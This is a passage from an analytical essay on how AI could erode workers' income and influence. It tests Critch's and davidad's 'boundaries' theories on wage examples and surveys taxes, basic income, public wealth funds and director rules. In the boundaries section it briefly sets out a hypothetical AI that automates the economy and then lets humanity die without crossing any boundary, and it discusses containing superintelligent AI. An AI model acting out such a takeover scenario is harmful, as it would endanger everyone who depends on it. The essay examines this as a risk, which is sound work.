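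The argument is about how people treat one another, so it doesn't obviously apply when Ana loses to a machine. But AI could make contests between people harsher. Suppose 100 people want 95 jobs, and only those with jobs get health insurance, so five people go without. If AI takes over 45 of the jobs, 50 people go without, and everyone has far more reason to see the other applicants as a threat. If everyone had a guaranteed income and nobody competed for work, Hussain's objection would no longer apply, even if people had lost all influence over the economy.

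Hussain argues that it can be right to give up wealth that would benefit everyone in order to make competition friendlier, because justice is about how people relate to one another as well as what they have. For the same reason, he thinks a hiring scheme that kept women out of positions of authority would be wrong even if it made every citizen richer. He would allow competitive markets with lower stakes and take some goods out of competition altogether. Under California's 1960 plan for higher education, students competed for places at the most selective public universities, but any adult resident who could benefit from teaching could attend a community college, however well others did.

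### Wrongs by traders and injustice in the rules

If Ana's rival wronged her, it should have behaved differently, but it is hard to say how. It could have charged the bakery $50 an hour, but the bakery would have paid ten times as much, and another AI-run firm would probably have offered $5 soon afterwards. The fact that someone else would have done the same doesn't excuse theft, but here it suggests that changing one firm's behaviour wouldn't have protected Ana for long.

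John Rawls argued in the 1970s that a long series of agreements, each fair on its own, can destroy the conditions that made them fair, for example by concentrating wealth until some people have no real choices. He concluded that the state has to keep correcting the results through taxes and inheritance law, and that people can then trade without working out how each deal affects society as a whole.

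The table applies the main views to Rosa, assuming that every AI-run firm has kept the law.

| View | Has a firm wronged her? | Should society correct the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick | No | Only if she falls below $1,000 |
| Mill | No | If competition no longer benefits people in general |
| Steiner | Not if it pays for the resources it uses | If she lacks her share of natural resources |
| Rawls | No | If other rules would make the worst-off better off |
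| Pettit | Possibly, if she depends on its goodwill | If she depends on anyone's goodwill |
| Wertheimer | Only if it pays her less than a competitive wage | Not on grounds of exploitation |
| Hussain | He judges institutions, not competitors | If basic goods depend on winning a job |

Mill, Steiner, Rawls and Hussain can therefore hold that no AI acted wrongly and still want the outcome corrected. Pettit can too, if the law is what leaves Rosa at someone's mercy, but Nozick can agree only in the extreme case.

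Cohen thought Rawls asked too little of individuals. As Hussain describes the dispute, Cohen objected to talented people who support equality when judging laws but then hold out for higher pay. By the same reasoning, the owner of an AI-run firm couldn't approve of helping Rosa through taxes and then consider herself free to keep as much as the tax rules allow.

Who should pay also depends on whether the problem is a wrong or an unjust rule. A wrongdoer owes the victim compensation, so Ana would have a claim against her rival. If the rules are unjust, everyone who gains from them should share the cost, including the bakery, which is $55 better off for every hour of bookkeeping it buys. The amount depends on the baseline. For 100 million people in Rosa's position, restoring their old income would cost $500 billion a year at the old prices, while bringing them up to an equal share would cost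 $2.5 trillion.

A firm's owners can also do wrong outside its trades. Rawls thought that people have a duty to help bring about just institutions when they can do so without sacrificing too much. On his view, the owners don't wrong Ana by undercutting her, but they would violate this duty if they used the profits to block a tax that justice required, even if their lobbying was legal.

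## Testing whether boundary theories can detect the loss

Philosophers still disagree about Rosa's baseline, but anyone who wants to build AI that doesn't wrong her needs a test that software can apply. Some AI safety researchers hope to base that test on boundaries. We can tell whether a cell's membrane is intact without deciding what a fair share is, and an AI could in principle check something similar for a person.

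Critch, who wrote the production web story, developed the idea in 2022 in his *«Boundaries» Sequence*, a series of posts that range from a gap he sees in game theory to the risk of human extinction. He treats boundaries as more basic than preferences because outsiders can often observe boundaries directly but must infer preferences from behaviour.

### How Critch defines a boundary

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a living system by four conditions, which a bacterium, a person or a nation could meet.

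1. It is a part of the world.
2. It has a boundary that roughly separates its inside from everything else.
3. The boundary has an active part, through which the inside affects the world, and a passive part, through which the world affects the inside.
4. The boundary and the inside together make decisions that keep all four conditions true.

A person's eyes and ears belong to the passive part of her boundary, and her speech and movements to the active part. The world affects her thoughts only through her senses, and other people learn her thoughts only from what she says and does. Statisticians call a set of variables that separates two other sets like this a Markov blanket. Once you know the blanket, knowing more about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. Critch calls his version "directed" because it distinguishes inward from outward influence, and "approximate" because some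 influence gets past real boundaries.

He measures the leaks in bits of information:

infiltration = *I*(*V*′, *A*′ ; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*)

exfiltration = *I*(*P*′, *E*′ ; *V* | *A*, *P*, *E*)

Here *V* is the inside, *A* the active part of the boundary, *P* the passive part and *E* the environment, and a dash marks the state a moment later. Infiltration is how much knowing the environment adds to a prediction of someone's next thoughts and actions, for an observer who already knows her current thoughts, actions and perceptions. Exfiltration is the same measure in the other direction.

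Suppose an employer tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, injects a sleeping worker with a drug that will make her sign a contract she would otherwise refuse. An observer who knew everything in her mind and senses couldn't tell whether she would sign, but one who also knew the result of the toss could, so the infiltration is one bit. If the employer instead emails her a better offer on heads, the toss affects her only through what she reads, so the infiltration is zero.

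Some boundary crossings are harmless. In Critch's example, two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Neither violates the other, because each decides to open its own membrane. Similarly, a patient can agree to let a surgeon cut her.

### What davidad hopes boundaries can do

The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has made boundaries part of a plan for controlling very capable AI. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes his deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which holds that there is a set of prohibitions that people can understand and AI can feasibly obey, and that obeying them would make an existential catastrophe unlikely. He is optimistic about this hypothesis mainly because of boundaries. He prefers the goal "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" to the far more ambitious goal of teaching AI everything people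 value. According to a summary of his plan, such an AI would prevent deaths from violence or pandemics but not from cancer, which grows inside the boundary.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) states the broader hope that most, if not all, active harm from AI amounts to breaking through the separation between people and their environment. Davidad claimed less in a 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, where he agreed that protecting boundaries wouldn't be enough for safety and that an AI would also need separate goals such as clean air and water. He wanted to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, "excluding humans from cooperation". Only the last seems like it could cover Ana's loss.

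### Testing the theory on a wage

Critch's interest in boundaries began with bargaining. The bargaining formula depends on what each side gets if the talks fail, which Nash originally treated as fixed. In practice, a negotiator can threaten to make the other side's fallback worse. Critch uses boundaries to protect the fallback. If nobody may invade your home or attack you, you can always walk away and mind your own business, and both sides bargain from that point.

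Suppose Lena visits clients for an accountancy firm that wants a person in the role and gains $50 an hour from her work. Her best other offer is desk bookkeeping at $30. She and the firm split the $20 surplus evenly, so she earns $40. Then other employers switch to AI for desk work, and her best other offer falls to $5. The surplus is now $45, so she earns $5 plus half of that, or $27.50.

| What happens | Lena's fallback | Her wage | Boundary violation? |
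|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $40 | No |
| Another applicant takes her best other offer | $26 | $38 | No |
| The firm threatens her with damage worth $10 an hour if she refuses | $20 | $35 | Yes, if carried out |
| AI takes over desk work | $5 | $27.50 | No |
| All her other offers disappear | $0 | $25 | No |

Critch's rule blocks the threat because the firm may not damage what is hers, so her fallback stays at $30 and her wage at $40. But AI costs her two and a half times as much as the threat would have, even though no one damages anything of hers.

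Lena still meets all four of Critch's conditions. She is still part of the world. Infiltration is zero because the bad news reaches her through her eyes, as an email or a shorter list of vacancies. Exfiltration is also zero, even if the firm's AI works out from her emails that she has no other offers, because that information left through her own actions. Only something like a brain scan would count as exfiltration, so the personalised prices discussed earlier would also pass.

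The third condition, the split between active and passive parts, is harder to apply. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant objected that both sides seem to control some parts of a boundary. A negotiated wage is one example, if it belongs to the boundary at all. Critch suggested measuring each side's control with the Shapley value, a formula for dividing credit for a joint result. Lena has less control over her wage than before, but Critch uses the measure only to sort features into active and passive, and losing control of a feature doesn't violate anything.

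For the fourth condition, Critch asks how well a decision rule predicts what a system will do. "Take the best deal on offer" predicts Lena as well at $27.50 as it did at $40. She can still feed herself, so her decisions still sustain her. Hunger would eventually make this condition fail, but only once she could no longer function, far too late for a useful warning.

The infiltration measure also depends on the possible histories it averages over. If the employer injected the worker with the drug every night, there would be no coin toss to learn about, and measured infiltration would fall to zero. One might therefore suspect that the measure misses the arrival of AI only because AI arrives everywhere at once.

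Davidad's definition avoids this problem by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In a comment on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024), he says that someone pierces a boundary when their action worsens the predictions of a model that assumes the boundary is intact. Lena's boundary is intact by this test too, because a model in which she reads her offers and picks the best one predicts her behavior equally well with or without AI.

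He was answering a reader's list of awkward cases:

- Offering someone a bad trade that you know she'll accept because of an advert she has just seen is definitely not a violation.
- Keeping a cure from a dying person is definitely not one, because it is an omission.
- Destroying all her sources of food without touching her is almost surely not one.
- Encasing her house in concrete while she is inside probably is, because people can normally walk out to the nearby streets.

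A theory that permits destroying her food must also permit outcompeting her for work. Davidad treated the food case as a reason to give AI some constructive goals, including providing water, food and a breathable atmosphere. He also called advertising a weak point of the concept and suggested that superhuman AI might have to be barred from communicating with people. That rule would eliminate AI negotiators and sales agents, but a firm could still sell $5 AI bookkeeping through a human receptionist.

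On Critch's account, $5 is also the correct starting point for the new negotiation. Lena's $30 came from another employer's willingness to hire her, which was always outside her boundary. Her boundary protects only what she could do at home. If that is worth nothing, her protected fallback is zero and her wage is $25. If she owned a smallholding that earned her $20 an hour, her wage couldn't fall below $35. How much she gains from having her boundary respected therefore depends on what she already has inside it.

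A reader of the compilation of boundary research put a more extreme version of the problem to its author. Suppose AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the systems that keep them alive. Everyone dies, even though the AI has not crossed anyone's boundary. The author replied that if the AI had promised to support people, breaking the promise would be a kind of theft. That reply depends on there being a promise, and Lena's other employers never promised to keep their offers open.

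### Drawing the boundary around a group

One way to repair the theory is to protect something larger than a person. Critch himself wants AI to respect humanity as a living system that works to continue its own existence. The formalism allows boundaries within boundaries. In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, the philosophers Michael Kirchhoff and Julian Kiverstein argue that the mind's boundary is also nested and can sometimes include objects in the environment.

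Suppose the boundary runs around Lena's town. Residents used to hire each other for desk jobs, and now money leaves the town to buy AI work from outside. This crosses the boundary, but the local employers chose it. Whether it is a violation depends on how the town makes decisions. If every resident may buy what they like, it isn't one. If a majority can vote to keep AI work out, it is, but the same majority could vote to keep out cheaper bread from the next town. If the boundary instead ran around the town's established bookkeepers, Ana herself would have violated it when she started out and took clients from an older firm.

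Somebody also has to choose which groups count. One reader of the post on formalising safety suggested that two friends who work well together have a membrane of their own that needs protecting, and was told that people don't value most of the membranes one could draw. A reader of the dialogue with davidad said that the boundaries of property and communities depend on culture, local laws and custom. If so, an AI can't find these boundaries just by measuring information, and the theory loses much of its advantage over arguing about fairness.

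A boundary around all of humanity avoids some of this, because competition between people takes place inside it. But machines have always been outside it. In 1830, English farm labourers smashed threshing machines that were taking their winter work, and a theory that condemned AI for lowering Lena's fallback would have to condemn the threshing machine as well. The theory would also miss most AI-run firms, because if people own the firm, its dealings with Lena are dealings between people. And humanity could keep perpetuating itself even if a few thousand owners prospered and everyone like Lena lived on $5 an hour.

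### Counting what a living system needs

The second half of Critch's definition comes closer to the problem. Besides a rule for how the system behaves, he describes a "situation rule" for how the environment behaves towards it. Critch says a system has a niche when its environment is hospitable enough for it to survive, and he has applied this idea to jobs.

This could help with a puzzle another reader raised. Cells let some viruses in through their own membranes, just as they let in nutrients, and the reader couldn't say how the two cases differ without mentioning the cell's preferences. On the niche view, nutrients keep the cell's decision-making going and the virus ends it. Cutting off the nutrients would then be harmful for the same reason as the virus, even though nothing crosses the membrane.

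To apply this to Lena, suppose she can't live on less than $20 an hour. Her $27.50 is enough, and her wage can't fall below $25 while the firm gains $50 from her work, however few other offers she has. If the firm's gain dropped to $30, a fallback of $5 would give her $17.50, and the theory would count that as a loss before she starved. It would also count a loss when the AI stops maintaining everything, whether or not the AI had made a promise. So a survival threshold detects absolute disempowerment, much as Nozick's proviso does, but misses relative disempowerment.

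Setting the threshold at her old $40 would detect the loss in the test case, but it would also count the applicant who cut her wage to $38 and an employer who lowered it by retiring as violators. Davidad agrees that institutions may have boundaries too, so Ana's firm could claim that it needed the bakery's fees as a cell needs sugar, and that the bakery therefore violated the firm's boundary by leaving.

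It is also unclear who would be violating the boundary. If 50 employers each withdraw a job offer to Lena, any one withdrawal alone would have left her with 49 others. A drought can cut off what she needs with nobody involved. Covering these cases turns a rule about what others may not do to her into a claim to be provided for, which somebody has to pay for. Davidad openly accepts this in his constructive goals and keeps the list short.

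### Treating exclusion from trade as a violation

Davidad's remark about excluding people from cooperation, an idea he borrows from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, suggests another repair. Asked for an example, he imagined an AI that understands what goes on inside people so well that it sees them as scenery, like video game characters that no player controls. Boundaries could identify the humans in the AI's model of the world, and the AI would then have to treat them as players in a cooperative game, in which groups gain by working together. He added that he hadn't thought much about this.

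Being a player doesn't guarantee much. Suppose Lena and the firm can produce $50 an hour together and nothing apart. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what they add across every order in which the players could join, so Lena and the firm get $25 each. Now add an AI that can do her job almost as well. It and the firm can produce $45 without her, and all three together still produce $50. Lena adds $50 if she joins after the firm but before the AI, which happens in one of the six possible orders. She adds $5 in the two orders where she joins last, and nothing in the other three. Her share is now (50 + 5 + 5)/6, or $10, so she has lost 60 per cent of her income even though the AI has treated her as a full player throughout.

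A rule against exclusion wouldn't apply to the original test either, because Lena still has an offer at $5. It would apply if she stopped getting offers, or if a network of AI-run companies stopped all dealings with people, as in Critch's production web. But if every refusal to trade were a violation, the bakery could never change bookkeepers, and forcing it to keep the same one would cross its own boundary.

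A narrower rule might forbid refusing to deal with someone because she is human, as employment law in many countries forbids refusing to hire her because of her race or sex. An AI-run firm that dealt only with other AIs out of habit would break this rule. But the rule would still allow a firm to choose AI bookkeeping because it cost $5 and a clerk cost $24, as happened in Ana's case.

Davidad's wider plan makes this kind of cooperation less necessary. He would keep superintelligent AI contained and take from it only plans for limited tasks that meet safety conditions, including respect for human boundaries. People would then never have to join a bargain among AIs or face a superhuman negotiator. But one of those limited tasks could be to automate an accountancy firm, and its accountants could still lose their jobs.

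Posts were still citing Critch's definition in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a formal version that protects the value of a person's fallback. Critch doesn't appear to rely on boundaries alone for this protection. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI* (2024), he treats "industrial dehumanization" as a route to extinction separate from losing control of AI, and he favours supporting industries that specifically serve humans. One reader replied that they didn't understand how encouraging such industries would work in practice.

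## Protecting income through taxes, dividends and shared ownership

Respecting Lena's boundary doesn't restore her wage, but a government could make up her loss if it could raise the money. Suppose an economy produces 100, and 60 of that goes to workers, who own no shares or land. AI raises output to 1,000, while workers' share falls to 5 per cent. Workers now earn 50 and the owners of capital receive 950. The table shows how much of the capital income a government would have to pass on to reach different targets.

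| Target for workers' income | Share of output | Needed from capital income | As a part of capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (their old income) | 6% | 10 | 1% |
| 120 (twice their old income) | 12% | 70 | 7% |
| 300 | 30% | 250 | 26% |
| 600 (their old share) | 60% | 550 | 58% |

A tax of about 1 per cent on capital income would prevent absolute disempowerment if prices stayed the same. But workers would then receive 6 per cent of the economy's income, down from 60 per cent. Restoring their old share would require a tax of about 58 per cent, so a policy that protects workers' living standards may do almost nothing to preserve their influence.

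The 1 per cent figure is also a minimum. In the earlier example with a fixed energy supply, people needed 20 of the world's 100 units. They would spend under 2 per cent of their income on energy if they received 60 per cent of all income, but 39 per cent if they received 6 per cent. In the second case, an income of 60 would no longer buy the same standard of living as before.

### What a government could tax

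A government couldn't raise the money from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on labour can bring in, given that people work less as the rate rises. As a share of output, it is

(1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

where *α* is capital's share of income and *ε* measures how strongly people's working hours respond to their take-home pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when labour gets 60 per cent of income, and 4.9 per cent when labour gets 5 per cent. US taxes now come to about 25 per cent of output.

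Korinek and Lockwood would tax consumption as long as people do most of the consuming. A constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth. At a rate of 25 per cent, $100 buys $80 of goods, whether the money came from a salary or an inheritance. The tax doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later.

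A consumption tax can restore workers' income, but not their share of total income if owners reinvest most of what they earn. Suppose the owners in the example spend a fifth of their 950 and reinvest the rest. A tax of under 6 per cent on what they buy would raise the 10 needed to restore workers' income. Restoring workers' share would take 550, and the owners spend only 190.

Taxes on AI services can work in the same way. A token tax applies to the text a language model produces, counted in tokens (short pieces of words). Korinek and Lockwood would collect it through value-added tax and exempt business use, because taxing what firms buy pushes them towards costlier ways of making the same thing. The bakery would pay no tax on its AI bookkeeping, and the government would collect the tax when someone bought a loaf. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* also treats consumption-based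 taxes as the main tool as long as people remain the main consumers.

A company could reduce a tax on each token by making its tokens longer, so a tax set as a percentage of the price would be harder to avoid. Customers could still avoid it by running a free model on their own computers. Moving the data centre abroad wouldn't do much to help the seller avoid it, since the European Union, for example, charges value-added tax on digital services according to where the customer lives.

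A compute tax falls on chips, and a robot tax falls on robots. Korinek and Lockwood treat both as taxes on capital, which discourage firms from investing. They would mainly save these taxes for a later stage, when AI systems reinvest most of what they produce. In their model of that stage, AI systems own all the capital, and an annual tax takes part of it for people to live on. The best tax rate in the model equals the rate at which people discount the future, which economists often put at around 4 per cent a year.

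Suppose the AIs' capital grows by 20 per cent a year before tax. A stock of 100 becomes 120, and a 4 per cent tax on that gives people 4.8. If people are less willing to postpone spending, the best rate in the same model rises to about 11 per cent, which gives them 13.2 in the first year. The stock then grows by 7 per cent a year instead of 15, so the lower rate gives people more each year from about year 14 onwards. The model gives weight only to what people consume, not to who controls the capital.

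Legislatures can usually repeal any of these taxes by an ordinary vote, and foreign governments can pressure them to do so. In June 2025 Canada dropped its 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue the day before the first payments were due, because Donald Trump had broken off trade talks over it.

### What happens when people get cash

The government could distribute tax revenue through a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount regularly, whatever they earn. The legislature sets the amount, and firms can avoid contributing only by avoiding the taxes that fund it.

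Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helped to fund the largest American trial, which began in 2020. The research group OpenResearch randomly chose 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. In results that Eva Vivalt and colleagues first published in 2024, the people who got $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and were 2 percentage points less likely to be in the workforce. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, so they kept most of the benefit of the $12,000 they received each year. They also had less stress and better access to food, but these gains faded after the first year.

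In a much longer trial in Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly promised adults in 44 randomly chosen villages about 75 US cents a day for 12 years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people in these villages worked as much overall as people in villages without payments, but less for employers and more in their own businesses.

These trials ease the worry that people with a guaranteed income will stop working, but that worry matters less if nobody wants to hire them. The Kenyan recipients could open shops because their neighbours had money and no AI-run firm was underselling them. The trials also can't show whether a government would keep paying people whose work it no longer needed, because a charity or a research group provided the money.

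A basic income also has to keep up with the economy. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, 2026) argue that once AI can do all essential work, the scarcest input will be the hardware it runs on, such as chips and robots, and the owners of that hardware would receive nearly all income. They therefore want taxes on capital to fund a basic income that rises with capital income. A payment that rises only with consumer prices could keep people fed while their share of total income fell towards zero.

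### Funds that the public owns

A government can become an owner itself instead of taxing owners every year. Alaska has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent decades. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states whose employment had previously followed a similar path. They found that the dividend had no clear effect on total employment, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' extra spending created jobs that offset any fall in people's willingness to work. The offset would be smaller if AI did the new jobs too.

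The dividend has been easier to cut than the fund. Alaska's constitution bars politicians from spending the fund's principal, but the dividend depends on ordinary law. In 1999 more than 80 per cent of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings for government. Yet in 2016, after oil prices fell, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for that year's dividend. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the dividend has to compete for money each year like other spending. Residents received $1,000 each in 2025, though the formula still in the law would have given them well over $3,000.

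Norway protects its fund mainly through political agreement. The central bank manages the money under rules that parliament approves, and governments aim to spend about 3 per cent of it a year, the return they expect after inflation. The fund invests only abroad, so Norway earns income even from companies it cannot tax. But parliament can change the spending rule with an ordinary majority. The fund also lost 14 per cent of its value in 2022.

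Norway's sovereign wealth fund may hold at most 10 per cent of the voting shares in any listed company, so it earns income from companies without controlling them. Owning shares can also make a government more cautious towards the companies. In November 2025 the country's parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for selling shares, partly because ministers feared that the rules might force the fund to sell its holdings in the largest American technology companies.

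#### Proposals from governments and AI companies

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a nationally managed US public wealth fund. According to the news site Brave New Coin, AI companies would provide part of the starting money, and the fund would invest in both AI developers and firms that use AI. All citizens would receive returns directly. Fortune (2026) reports that the proposal also suggested raising taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the richest people, and exploring taxes related to automated labour. OpenAI would benefit if the fund bought its shares, and its costs would depend on how much of the starting money it had to provide.

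Trump also planned to discuss giving Americans shares in AI companies, Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, although there was no legal mechanism for doing so. The US government had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne (2026) has called in *A Piece of the Machine* for a National AI Dividend Fund that would help to build AI infrastructure and share the proceeds.

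Senator Bernie Sanders has made the most far-reaching proposal. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI* describes his bill, which would require leading AI firms with at least $200 million in annual revenue to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. Companies would have to separate their AI business from the rest. The fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or about $1,030 for each American. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use the fund's votes to block harmful decisions. According to Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry*, Sanders cited Alaska as a precedent.

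A payment of $1,030 is about 2 per cent of a bookkeeping clerk's median wage. But if the fund's value grew almost 24-fold, as capital income does in the opening example, the dividend would reach about $24,000 at today's prices. Korinek and Lockwood recommend public shareholdings partly because these pay little if AI disappoints and a lot if it replaces workers on a large scale.

The bill also comes closest to protecting influence. It would give the public half of the covered firms. Restoring workers' old share would take 58 per cent of all capital income, and the covered firms hold only part of the economy's capital. The public's half would shrink to a quarter in 28 years if the firms earned 30 per cent a year and private owners reinvested everything while the fund paid out 5 points of its return.

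AI companies' own plans are smaller. On 18 October 2026 Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5 per cent of the company's shares if shareholders approve. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's 'Public Good' Share Pledge* puts that stake at $75 billion to $100 billion, based on possible valuations for Anthropic's stock market listing. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of its value each year to all Americans, each would get $11 to $15 a year, though Anthropic may direct the money to non-profits or particular groups.

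Anthropic would wholly own the fund. The company's board could add 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a baseline it hasn't announced. If each rise counts from the last, a tenfold increase would allow five additions, bringing the total to 15 per cent, but the board wouldn't have to make any of them. Boston 25 News' *AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth* notes that AI companies haven't yet settled who will choose the beneficiaries or how transparent their plans will be. Anthropic has said the shares won't pay for lobbying or political donations.

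Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a government fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and trouble making a profit. The US would also start from a weaker position than Norway, which saved money it already had. A government that borrows to buy shares gains only if the shares earn more than the interest on its debt.

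### Capital accounts for every citizen

A capital account gives shares to individuals. Julian Le Grand, for example, has argued for universal basic capital, which *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) describes as giving every citizen an equity stake.

The closest existing policy is the American "Trump Accounts", which a 2025 law created. The Treasury puts $1,000 into an account for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028, and families may add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the child generally can't withdraw it before turning 18. According to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026), the Treasury wants to enrol up to 60 million children automatically. Donors can also use these accounts, and Elon Musk has promised one SpaceX share, worth about $146 at the time, to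 "every kid in America" in 2027.

If shares earn 5 per cent a year after inflation, the Treasury's $1,000 will be worth $2,400 when the child turns 18. If automation raised the return to 30 per cent, it would be worth $112,000, more than half of the $195,000 that Ana would need to live off that return. But a family that also paid in $5,000 every year would have about $143,000 even at 5 per cent. Accounts that rely on family contributions would therefore mostly pass on existing inequality. The children's accounts also do nothing for adults who have already lost their wages.

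Shares held in a citizen's own account are harder for a government to take back than a yearly payment, because the citizen controls them. But she can usually sell them. In 1992 Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs for very little or handed them to investment funds that collapsed, and much of Russian industry ended up with managers and a few rich investors. In 1994 John Roemer proposed giving citizens coupons that they could exchange for company shares but never for cash. The coupons would return to the state when the holder died. This would keep people from quickly selling for cash, though companies could still escape the scheme by staying private.

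Altman has suggested a third kind of asset, "universal basic compute", which Futurism describes as free access to AI for people who can't afford it. If people could also sell their allowance, it would work like a dividend paid in computing time. To protect their share, the allowance would have to be a fixed percentage of all computing, which would grow as companies built more, rather than a fixed number of hours.

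### Whether the taxes would slow growth

Korinek and Lockwood prove that, under standard assumptions, a government can replace any tax on the normal return to capital with a consumption tax that leaves nobody worse off. The normal return is the minimum an investor needs to invest. Any return above that is economic rent, which a government can tax without discouraging investment. If someone would have built a data centre for an annual return of 8 per cent and earns 30 per cent, the other 22 percentage points could go to the public.

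Rent is hard to distinguish from the reward for taking a risk. Suppose an investor puts $100 into each of five AI companies. Four fail and the fifth returns $600, so she has made $100 on $500. A 50 per cent tax on the winner's $500 gain would leave her with $350, and she would stop investing unless she could deduct her losses.

A tax of 1 per cent of capital income is unlikely to change many investment decisions, so the objection is weak for a government that only wants to restore people's old income. Some automation also happens because of tax breaks. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* reviews research that finds tax codes favour capital over labour, which leads firms to adopt machines that save payroll costs without making the economy more productive. Korinek and Lockwood write that when American firms deduct both interest and fast depreciation, the tax on a debt-funded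 investment can be negative. Ending such subsidies could raise money without slowing useful investment.

The objection is much stronger against taking 58 per cent. The effect would depend partly on whether people spent the money or reinvested it. A public fund that reinvested its income would keep capital growing, but people would have less to live on in the meantime. Private investors who expected a second seizure would also invest less. If they thought there was a 10 per cent chance each year of losing half their shares, they would want an annual return about 5 percentage points higher before investing.

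### Whether the money would leave

Multinational firms can report their profits wherever taxes are lowest. Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that such firms moved 36 per cent of their foreign profits to tax havens in 2015. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for large multinationals. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups, which include most of the leading AI companies, from the tax's main rules.

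A country with no AI companies of its own has a bigger problem. Suppose foreigners own 80 per cent of the capital in the opening example, and the government can't tax their income. That leaves 190 of capital income to tax. Restoring workers' old income would still take only about 5 per cent of that, but restoring their old share would take 550, nearly three times the amount available. Growiec and colleagues point out that it makes no difference to the people of such a country whether the gains go to foreigners or to AIs that own themselves.

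*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models the same problem by varying how much of the AI technology foreigners own. It also reports that the International Monetary Fund and Brookings, an American research institute, prefer broad taxes on capital or consumption to a special tax on AI. Brookings published Korinek and Lockwood's paper, and discloses that Korinek sits unpaid on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council. A consumption tax is the best response to capital flight, because customers are harder to move than profits. But it would raise little in poor countries if people there have lost their wages and foreigners do most of the spending elsewhere.

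A tax that companies pay in shares would be harder to avoid in later years, because the government would keep its stake wherever the companies moved their profits. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) credits Bearer-Friend and Polcz with a proposal of this kind for generative AI firms. But companies that expected the tax could move their headquarters abroad before it took effect, and a government can hardly demand shares in a foreign company that doesn't sell to it.

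### Depending on whoever pays

Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that lives on AI profits has little reason to listen to its citizens. If they are right, who controls the money matters as much as the amount. Anthropic's board could decide never to enlarge the company's fund, and Lena would have no legal claim on the money. Alaskans elected the governor who halved their dividend, and they could vote him out. Under the Sanders bill, Lena would be one of hundreds of millions of owners, but seven commissioners would cast the votes attached to her shares. The New Republic adds that the public would come to depend on the success of companies that replace American workers and build unpopular data centres.

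Shares held in an account in Lena's own name would protect her more than a promise from a government or a company. To take them, a government would have to seize property from millions of voters at once, whereas Alaska's governor needed only a veto to halve the state's dividend. The shares could also carry voting rights, which she could lend to a union or consumer group she trusted. But a government could still tax the account heavily, and its value would depend on companies that might have little need for her as a customer or a worker.

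## Keeping humans in jobs, boardrooms and contracts by law

Taxes and shares could give Lena an income without giving any firm a reason to need her. A legislature could instead require firms to use people, for example by making a person check every set of books an AI produces. If the rule works as intended, a clerk's careful six-minute check would add $2.40 to the cost of each hour's work from Ana's rival. The price might rise from $5 to $7.40, and one clerk would check work that ten used to do. Firms could also avoid careful checks. If the rule binds only firms in one state, the bakery can buy unchecked work from a firm in the next. If the rule asks only for a signature, the clerk can click "approve" every 15 seconds, at a cost of 10 cents each time.

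Based on this example, a rule that reserves a role for people should pass three tests. It should survive competition from places without such a rule, leave the person with real decisions to make, and put the cost on someone who can afford it.

### Human directors

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs about two thirds of Fortune 500 companies, requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. In 2014 a venture capital firm claimed to have appointed a program called Vital to its board. Business Law Today notes that Vital had no vote, and that a Delaware company couldn't lawfully have made it a director.

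Delaware's rule that directors must be natural persons requires very little of them. A board can have a single member, who can approve a decision by email without holding a meeting. Directors also have full legal protection when they rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees or carefully chosen experts. *AI In The C-Suite* (2026) examines this protection in relation to AI. It covers experts who are persons, so it may not extend to advice straight from an AI, but a human officer can adopt the AI's report as her own. Delaware does not require officers, such as the chief executive, to be natural persons. Nevada does, while the position in California is unclear, according to the legal news site National Law Review.

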